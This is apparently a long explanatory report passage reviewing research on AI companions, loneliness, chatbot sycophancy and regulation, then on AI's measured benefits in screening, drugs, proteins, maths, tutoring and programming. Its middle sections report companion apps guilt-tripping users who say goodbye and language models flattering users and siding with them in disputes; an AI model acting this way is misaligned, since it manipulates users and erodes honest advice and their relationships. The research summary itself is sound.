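Younger adults use AI for these purposes more than older adults. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of the youngest generation had asked AI for personal advice, compared with 6% of baby boomers. The 5% could be too low, because some people may not admit to a stranger on the telephone that they confide in a chatbot.

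Many more people expect AI to damage relationships than report damage to their own. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of American adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to improve that ability. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults about their own relationships in 2026, 7% said using chatbots hurt those relationships, 6% said it helped and 35% said it did neither. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so roughly one user in seven reported harm. The gap may exist because people are too pessimistic about other people's relationships, because the first question was about the future, or because people don't notice a friendship that fades because they call less often.

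### Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

A short conversation with an AI companion can reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, tested this. In one experiment, which the researchers describe in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, about 600 people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Talking to a person lowered loneliness by 19 percentage points, and talking to the companion lowered it by roughly as much. Watching YouTube and doing nothing didn't help.

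That is a real benefit, and the test was fair because the alternatives included what lonely people often do instead. But the person in the experiment was a stranger online, and participants rated their loneliness straight after the conversation. A friend also provides things that a 15-minute test can't detect, such as a lift to the hospital.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial in which 296 students in their first term at university spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot may improve how people feel during a conversation without changing their situation, whereas a student who texts another student for two weeks gets to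 know somebody at the university.

Other trials have mostly found that chatbots neither help nor harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

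Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that people who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their relationships. They call this a possible cause for concern. However, their measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, and they did not randomly assign people to see the chatbot as human. The result therefore suggests who might be most affected, but not whether they would be better or worse off.

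Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of these trials. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions made jokes, claimed experiences of their own and expressed interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 adults in the trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

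The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with the colder ones, but they did make people more attached. Sadness when conversations ended was about six points higher on a 100-point scale, and people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In the first session, the friendlier versions scored 11 points higher than the colder ones for how engaging they were, but by the twentieth they scored only 4 points higher.

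About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a friendly version rather than a cold one. Attachment was highest for moderately friendly versions, and they calculated that typical models released in 2025 were close to that level of friendliness. This is worrying, but four weeks is a short time, and becoming attached to a chatbot isn't the same as seeing less of one's friends.

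The same trial found that people who discussed emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 48th. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because that group did about as well as people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group did better than them. However, Kirk and colleagues hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

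The evidence is more favourable for an app that encourages its users to do something. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app that combines a chatbot coach with short well-being exercises, at three American colleges. Students who got the app reported a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness than students on a waiting list. Students on the waiting list knew they weren't getting the app, so some of the benefit may come from expectation. Still, a chatbot that encourages students to spend time with other people seems more promising than a companion chatbot that keeps them talking to it.

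Older people who live alone may have the most to gain, but researchers have done little testing with them. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants in total. Loneliness fell on average, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be anything from a huge benefit to a large harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, which reported that a care robot reduced both isolation and loneliness. It also mentions other robot studies that found no significant effect.

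### Why heavy users may be lonelier

The best-known result against chatbots comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

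In a randomised trial, Fang and colleagues assigned people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. People chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot beyond a required minimum, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation.

Such a correlation can appear even when chatbots have no effect on anyone. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 are lonely, and half of them become heavy users because they want company. A tenth of the other 800 also become heavy users. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users are lonely, or 56%, compared with 12% of everyone else.

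Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of this problem. But if someone's relationship ends in the second week, she may become lonelier and also spend more time on ChatGPT, and adjusting for her loneliness at the start can't correct for that.

The factors that Fang and colleagues did randomise had small effects. People assigned to use voice were slightly less lonely than people assigned to use text, and people assigned to have personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. Even these comparisons could be slightly biased, because they adjusted for time spent, which the type of chatbot itself affected. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the trial, but every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused these changes.

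Following people for longer gives only limited help in answering this question. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at first tended to use it more for companionship a year later. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with people in person, and less time with people was associated with lower well-being. One would expect this pattern if AI companions replace friends.

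This pattern would also appear if people with few friends turn to AI companions. Zhang and colleagues measured both chatbot use and time with other people in the second survey, so they can't show which changed first. How heavily people used the app in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The 63% of original participants who did not return for the second survey may also have differed from those who did.

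Other surveys have found similar correlations. 404 Media reports on a study that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and linked chatbot use with loneliness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social circles who turn to companions for emotional support. This matters because companions are supposed to help these people, but people probably also seek more support when they feel worse. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, concludes that researchers have documented displacement of human contact for some groups but have not measured it as a causal effect across the population.

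A person can easily find ten minutes a day for a chatbot without spending less time with friends, so the trials are very weak evidence about someone who talks to one for three hours a day. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign people to that much use for a year, but researchers could instead pay a random half of heavy users to stop for a few months, then compare how often each half saw other people.

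Some companies try to lengthen conversations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. A company that earns money from users' attention has reason to use these tactics whether or not they make anyone lonelier.

### What does constant agreement do?

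People already act on personal advice from chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. The quality of the advice therefore matters, and the main complaint about it is sycophancy, which means that language models tend to flatter users and agree with them too much.

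Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading models with people who gave advice on the same questions. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided against the writer in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

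They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic chatbot and half got a non-sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, the latter a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people only imagined being in a dispute.

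A 2025 preprint of this work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggests a reason. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to discuss their side of the dispute. A good friend often does discuss the other side, even though it's annoying to hear at the time.

This is good evidence that sycophantic advice is worse for relationships than candid advice. It doesn't show that people who consult a chatbot apologise less than people who consult nobody, because every group in these experiments received advice. It also doesn't show that chatbots are worse than friends or family, who might take the user's side too. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots mostly with strangers on Reddit and newspaper columnists, who can be blunt without risking a relationship.

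Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. One study lasted three weeks and used a sample representative of the American population. By the end of it, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, although they didn't think its advice was better.

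This trial comes closest of all the trials to showing that AI can change how people feel about each other. A friend who gets tired or disagrees may seem worse after three weeks of using a chatbot that never does either. But lower satisfaction does not necessarily mean that people see their friends less often.

A different experiment had more reassuring results for the same models. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Then some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some decided without a chatbot.

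The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering on average 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, when they should have moved apart if the sycophancy had strengthened their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. Even the more sycophantic version did not push people significantly further apart than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

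The two sets of results don't contradict each other. Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no AI, which is the more useful comparison for deciding whether the world is better off with it. But a person deciding how to invest has no hurt feelings to protect, and the chatbot can supply facts he lacks. When a woman describes a quarrel with her husband, the chatbot gets only her account, and most of the missing information would have to come from him. Flattery could easily do more damage in a quarrel than in an investment decision. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' experiment with a group that got no advice would settle much of this.

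The experiments seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, which would give companies a reason to keep it sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed their extra-sycophantic version less and thought it less useful. The most likely explanation is that people like roughly the amount of flattery current models provide. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. That is mildly good news, though it also suggests that the market won't reduce flattery without outside pressure.

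Chatbots can also help people practise disagreement. In *Rehearsal* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues built a system in which a language model plays the other side in a conflict and suggests how the conversation might have gone with different replies. Forty people, who had either practised with the system or read about the same theory, then had a dispute with an actor without any help. Those who had practised used 67% fewer competitive tactics and about twice as many cooperative ones. The sample was small, but the result shows that a chatbot that argues back can teach people to handle disagreement, a skill that a flattering chatbot may weaken.

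### When AI takes the other person's place

A lonely person can put the phone away, but someone who rings a bank that has automated its help line can't choose to talk to a clerk. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said pursuing lower costs had hurt quality, and the company started hiring people for the work again.

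Small encounters with service workers have some value, even if few people would call them companionship. In *Is Efficiency Overrated?* (2014), Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn asked some customers at a coffee shop to be as quick as possible and others to smile and chat with the barista. Those who chatted left in a better mood and felt a greater sense of belonging. A customer who lives alone may speak to no one else that day. There is still little evidence on how much of this contact AI has removed, as opposed to older inventions such as cash machines and online shopping.

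AI can also come between people who are still dealing with each other, for instance when a landlord lets a chatbot answer his tenants. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues studied this in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an online experiment in which 3,552 people played simple two-player games for money. In a typical game of this kind, one player can keep $10 or send it to the other, who then receives $30 and decides how much to give back. Both gain if the first player trusts the second and the second returns a fair share.

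People were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative in games when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. Another person still stood to gain or lose from the result, so a sensible refusal to be generous to a machine does not fully explain this behaviour. People's behaviour did not get worse when they were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT. They could not reliably tell the difference, and they often handed their own decisions to ChatGPT, especially when the other player would not find out.

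This result counts against the idea that honesty about AI will solve the problem. Tenants may treat landlords worse if landlords must disclose their chatbots, but without that requirement, tenants may trust a chatbot because they think it is a person. The experiment used a game between strangers, so it probably exaggerates the effect on people who know each other, and people may react less strongly as they get used to AI. Even so, it is the clearest randomised evidence that bringing AI into dealings between people can make them treat each other worse.

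### Is simulated care worth having?

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, would object to AI companions even if every trial showed that they reduced loneliness. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes an elderly woman in a nursing home who was sad about her son and stroked a robot seal, trying to comfort it as she wished to be comforted. The people who had brought the robot considered this a success. Turkle was troubled that the woman was confiding her sadness to something that could not understand it, and that the people around her were content with this.

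She argues that simulated care isn't care. A chatbot can produce the same words as a friend who sits with someone after a funeral, but unlike the friend, it has no losses of its own to help it understand the death, and it hasn't given up an evening to be there. She also argues that people who get used to company that requires nothing of them may expect less from one another, and offer less.

The usual reply is that Turkle compares the robot with a good friend, which many people don't have. A chatbot might be an improvement for a widower who spends his evenings watching television. It is also available at three in the morning, and some people will tell it things they are too ashamed to tell a doctor. De Freitas says in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that even brief artificial conversations can bring emotional relief. People can feel this relief without believing that the chatbot cares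 about them, just as a novel can comfort a reader who knows its characters don't exist.

This reply answers the first part of her argument well, but it is weaker against the second, which concerns how other people act once a substitute exists. If a robot costs a care home less than a weekly visitor, the residents might lose the visitor. The reply also assumes that the alternative to a chatbot is no company at all. In the UBC trial, the alternative was a randomly chosen fellow student, who cost almost nothing and helped more. Lonely people are often near other lonely people, and software that introduced them to each other could do more good than a chatbot.

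The trial by Kirk and colleagues also gives some support to Turkle's first point. Over four weeks, people grew sadder about parting from the chatbot but felt less understood by it. One would hope to feel more understood by a new friend over time.

### Rules in California and China

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, about two months after a similar law in New York. If a reasonable person might think that a companion chatbot is human, its operator must make clear that it isn't. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, such as referring them to a crisis line. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and at least every three hours it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation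 can sue.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and appear to go further. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, to watch for signs of emotional dependence and to have a person take over when a user talks explicitly about suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The draft also barred providers from designing a service to replace social contact. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing features before the rules began.

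The Chinese draft addresses the worry about lost contact more directly, but a regulator would find it hard to prove what a company intended. To judge who is becoming dependent, a company also has to monitor its users' most private conversations, which is a considerable drawback in a country where the government can demand the records.

California's reminders and disclosures cost little and do little harm, but the experiments give no strong reason to expect them to help much. In one of Cheng and colleagues' studies, everyone read advice that an AI had written, but the researchers told some people that a person had written it. Flattering advice had about the same effect on them as on the others. A chatbot can also comply with the Californian law and remind its users to take breaks while still telling them that they were right.

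## What would a world without advanced AI lose?

Someone who would happily do without AI companions may still want software to check her mammogram. The main benefits people claim for AI are in medicine, science, education and work, apart from everyday help from chatbots, which economists try to value in money. Researchers have measured some of these gains quite carefully, but the largest are still forecasts and depend on more capable systems than those that produced the measured gains.

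### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial that tested an alternative in 105,934 women. For half of them, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones.

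Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI increased the number of cancers detected by 29% and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer both with and without AI support, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms.

Finding more cancers helps only if those cancers would have done harm, and some tumours never do. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which turn up between screenings and tend to be aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 12% fewer with AI, but Gommers and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 35% fewer to 18% more. They designed the trial to check that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and AI met that standard.

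*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. The next screening would presumably have caught many of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The paper's expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

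Nobody yet knows whether the method saves lives. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial tested one AI system in one country and did not measure long-term outcomes. The best-supported result is that the method saves radiologists time, which is useful where radiologists are scarce.

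The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the strongest evidence for AI in diagnosis comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the software's only job is to point things out in images.

### Drugs designed with AI

Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that, as of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI.

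The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda, which expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Takeda says that in its main trials, about 70% of patients on the pill had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes another trial in which the pill cleared the skin completely more than 2.5 times as often as a rival already on the market.

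The drug looks very good, but it is a poor argument for advanced AI. The company that discovered it combined physics simulations with machine learning, and the company's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". His team identified the compound in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so a world that had stopped at narrow AI would have it too.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has a better claim to the label because Insilico Medicine used generative AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, published by Excélsior, reports that in an early trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose over 12 weeks by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. That is promising, but results from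 such a small, short trial could easily be misleading. Insilico Medicine (2026) began the last stage of testing in September, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years even if all goes well.

Across the industry, AI has helped most with the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites an analysis in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed this stage, whereas about 70% of drugs normally do. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 40% succeeded in the same analysis, no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable comparison, 45% against 29% for the industry, but it is based on limited data.

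If AI raised success in the first stage from 70% to 85% and changed nothing else, patients would get about a fifth more new drugs (0.85 / 0.70 ≈ 1.21). That would be welcome but would not transform medicine. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of Insilico, has an incentive to claim more, but he told City News Service that AI drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few had finished late-stage trials. At the same event, the chemist Michael Levitt explained that researchers can model atoms and proteins well on a computer, but "we don't have good computer models for patients".

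### Proteins and proofs

AlphaFold is a strong example of AI changing a whole science. Biologists need to know a protein's shape to understand what it does, and finding one by experiment can take months or years. In about 50 years, they had worked out roughly 200,000 shapes. By 2022, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had put more than 200 million predicted shapes online for anyone to use. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

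Biologists still need to check AlphaFold's predictions. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared them with experimental data and found that even some predictions made with very high confidence were wrong in places. A biologist who wants to know how a drug binds to a protein would be unwise to rely on the prediction alone. But using AlphaFold to decide which experiment to do next saves a lot of work.

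AI's striking results in mathematics came in 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. In July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on the original version.

Solving a problem with a known answer only tests a model's ability. OpenAI went further in October 2026, when it published 722 maths manuscripts by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). They include a proof of one family of cases of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem.

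Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. An error in the reasoning is very unlikely to pass this check, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and experts need a long time to check hundreds of papers. It is also too early to say how many of the results matter outside mathematics.

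### Learning with and without the answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with AI at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutoring version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton). The rest had only their textbooks and notes.

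During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than in the group without AI. When the students then took a test on their own, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI. So the tutor did little or no harm, but the much higher practice grades did not lead to more learning.

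Bastani and colleagues think the first group used the chatbot as a crutch. A student who asks for the answer finishes the exercise without doing the work that would have taught her something.

A trial at Harvard had a much better result. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 physics students study one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class with group exercises. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. Their teachers had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and instructed it to reveal only one step at a time. However, the students were unusually able. They also took the test straight afterwards, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

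The results of the two trials are fairly consistent, given what the software did in each. Neither of the carefully designed tutors did harm, and students learned a good deal from one of them. But most students have the ordinary chatbot on their phones, and nobody requires them to use a carefully designed tutor instead.

Teachers may also take the short cut. FutureEd describes a draft study of 193 Turkish teachers and more than 2,800 students, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish studies, suspects that teachers let AI produce their homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. Experienced professionals can also lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of their colonoscopies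 before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. Other things may have changed in those months, but an estimate of AI's benefits in colonoscopy should allow for some loss of skill.

### More code, few more programs

AI has changed work most in software, where the size of the gain depends on what one counts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The company counted pull requests, bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before the announcement.

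AI did not cause all of that. He and colleagues compared developers with their co-workers in the same month, and their preferred estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave much smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use.

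The company's developers together submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers did not undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but problems that take a year to appear would not show up in that measure.

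Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through every stage of making software. The gain shrinks at each stage:

| What a developer produces | Output with all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
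| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The company in the other study measured its success at a stage where the gain is still large. If it had counted finished products, it might have reported a much smaller gain.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which code and human work are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code (C) and human work (H) matter equally at one stage, output at that stage is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Suppose both start at 1. If AI doubles the code and people do no more work than before, output rises by 21%. If AI supplies unlimited code, output rises by only 26%, because somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

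Users have gained even less so far. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where gains could be larger. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that the limits come from ways of working that predate AI. He advises companies to move people to the later stages.

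These studies compare people who chose to use AI, or chose when to start. There is randomised evidence for an older tool that only suggests how to finish a line of code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

### A century of medicine in a decade

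None of this comes close to what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct experiments and runs in millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts that such AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. By then, he thinks, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. (Some people take the prospect of longer lives as a reason to accept a risk of catastrophe.)

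Amodei runs a company that sells AI, but his essay is more careful than its conclusions suggest. He accepts that cells grow at their own pace and that intelligence can't replace missing data, so he rejects a speed-up of a hundred or a thousand times. He argues for a tenfold speed-up on the grounds that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most of the progress in biology. Talented people make a disproportionate share of these discoveries, he says, so more talent should produce more.

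Niko McCarty replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2025) that biology will not speed up that much unless people get far better at running experiments quickly and collecting good data. Even if an AI designs an excellent experiment on human cells, the cells still take about a day to divide.

The history of drug research also favours caution. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, chemists learned to make and test molecules hundreds of times faster. One explanation, from Scannell and Jim Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), is that testing ten times as many molecules helps less than slightly improving how well the laboratory test predicts what happens in patients.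 AI would have the same limitation as those earlier technologies if it only produced more candidates. It could overcome this by learning to predict patients' responses, but Levitt says it lacks that ability.

Clinical trials are the bottleneck that critics mention most. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He has a point, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. Insilico's current trial has 320 patients. If its drug were twice as effective as the company hopes, about 80 would be enough. Recruiting 80 people is much quicker, but each would still have to take the drug for 52 weeks, and small trials miss rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients.

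Slow trials delay the first results more than they limit the total number of results, since hospitals can run many trials at once. With ten times as many good drugs and ten times as many trials, patients would wait years for the first cure and then get cures ten times as fast as now. But there aren't ten times as many patients, nurses and clinics, so Amodei's decade seems too short for approved treatments, though not obviously too short for the discoveries behind them.

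### Could AI make other disasters less likely?

Advanced AI might also reduce the danger from other technologies, such as engineered viruses. This is probably the most serious argument for advanced AI from people who worry mainly about extinction.

Pandemics are the usual example, and how much a better vaccine designer would help depends on whether design is the slow step. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it in December. A superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days of those eleven months, because trials and manufacturing took up the rest. Better designers might well make the difference for HIV, since nobody has designed a vaccine that works after 40 years of trying.

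Several of the best defences against pandemics need little or no AI. Governments could test sewage for unfamiliar viruses, stockpile good masks and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what customers order. Advanced AI would add something to these defences, but it could also teach more people how to build a virus.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours. By those estimates, AI that eliminated the danger from engineered pandemics would still add about three times as much danger as it removed. These are one careful person's guesses, and someone who thinks AI is much safer could accept the argument for building it to prevent other disasters. But that argument supports building safe AI eventually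 more than building it soon, unless the other disasters are likely to happen in the meantime.

### Would narrow AI be enough?

People who want narrow AI without advanced AI can keep much of what researchers have measured, but very little of what Amodei forecasts.

| Benefit | What produces it | Would narrow AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Better breast screening | Software that reads one kind of image | Yes |
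| Protein structures | AlphaFold | Yes |
| New drug candidates | Mostly models of molecules and proteins | Largely, so far |
| Mathematical proofs | OpenAI's unreleased model | Perhaps, if developers built systems only for mathematics |
| Tutoring | A general chatbot with strict instructions | No, but a 2023 model was good enough |
| Faster programming | Suggestions as one types, and now agents | For the suggestions, yes; for the agents, hardly |
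| A century of medicine in a decade | Nothing that exists yet | Probably not |

The tutors in Turkey and at Harvard both ran on versions of GPT-4. Freezing general AI at that level, rather than going back to narrow AI, would keep every benefit those trials demonstrated.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a more exact boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, as they are combined in a capable human worker. AlphaFold is highly intelligent within its field, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can't do much besides drive. Aguirre would allow powerful tools with one or two of these qualities and, for now, prevent systems that have all three. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems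 with all three, and cap the computing power used for any one system at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it.

An inspector could check the cap, but it limits computing rather than ability. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a limit that is safe one year might not be safe five years later.

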